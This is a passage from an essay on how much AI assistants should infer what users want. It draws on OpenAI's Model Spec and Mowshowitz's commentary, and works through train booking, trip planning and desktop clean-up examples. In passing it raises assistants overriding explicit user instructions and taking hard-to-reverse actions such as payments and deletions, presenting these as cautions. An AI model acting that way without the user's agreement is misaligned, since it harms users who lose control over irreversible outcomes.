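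There are good reasons not to let assistants infer too much. A prior based on the average person fails most often for people who aren't average, and an assistant that usually guesses right gives its users little reason to check. Better models will guess right more often, but this may make the remaining errors harder to notice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that it wants models to follow instructions rather than the company's view of what is good for society because it doesn't want to be in the position of deciding moral questions for everyone. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the spec, Mowshowitz accepts that following what people mean helps and that language models are good at it, but doubts that it will be enough once systems become much more capable.

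The more explicit a person has been, the weaker the case for inferring what she wants. An assistant can choose her seat and platform, which she hasn't mentioned, but it shouldn't change "slowest" to "fastest" without her agreement. The train with the six-hour wait falls between these cases, because she asked for the slowest train but almost certainly didn't mean that one. The assistant should tell her about the wait and offer a slow direct train.

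OpenAI's 2025 document shows a way to do this for larger tasks. Before booking a business trip to London, the assistant lists what it is about to do, including a guess that the user prefers non-stop flights, and waits for corrections. The user can fix several wrong guesses in one reply if she reads the list.

A user can steer a drifting robotic arm back, and Harrell can repeat a sentence, but payments and file deletions are harder to reverse. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October 2026 Spec lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Both experienced and careless users can therefore skip the safeguards.

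When the assistant can't ask, or shouldn't ask too often, it can choose an action that is easy to undo. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. If the assistant with the cluttered desktop moved the files to an archive folder, the user might lose 5 points from a wrong guess instead of 100. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the chance that she wanted to keep the files on her desktop was above 20%. Even if the assistant was overconfident here too, she could still get her files back.
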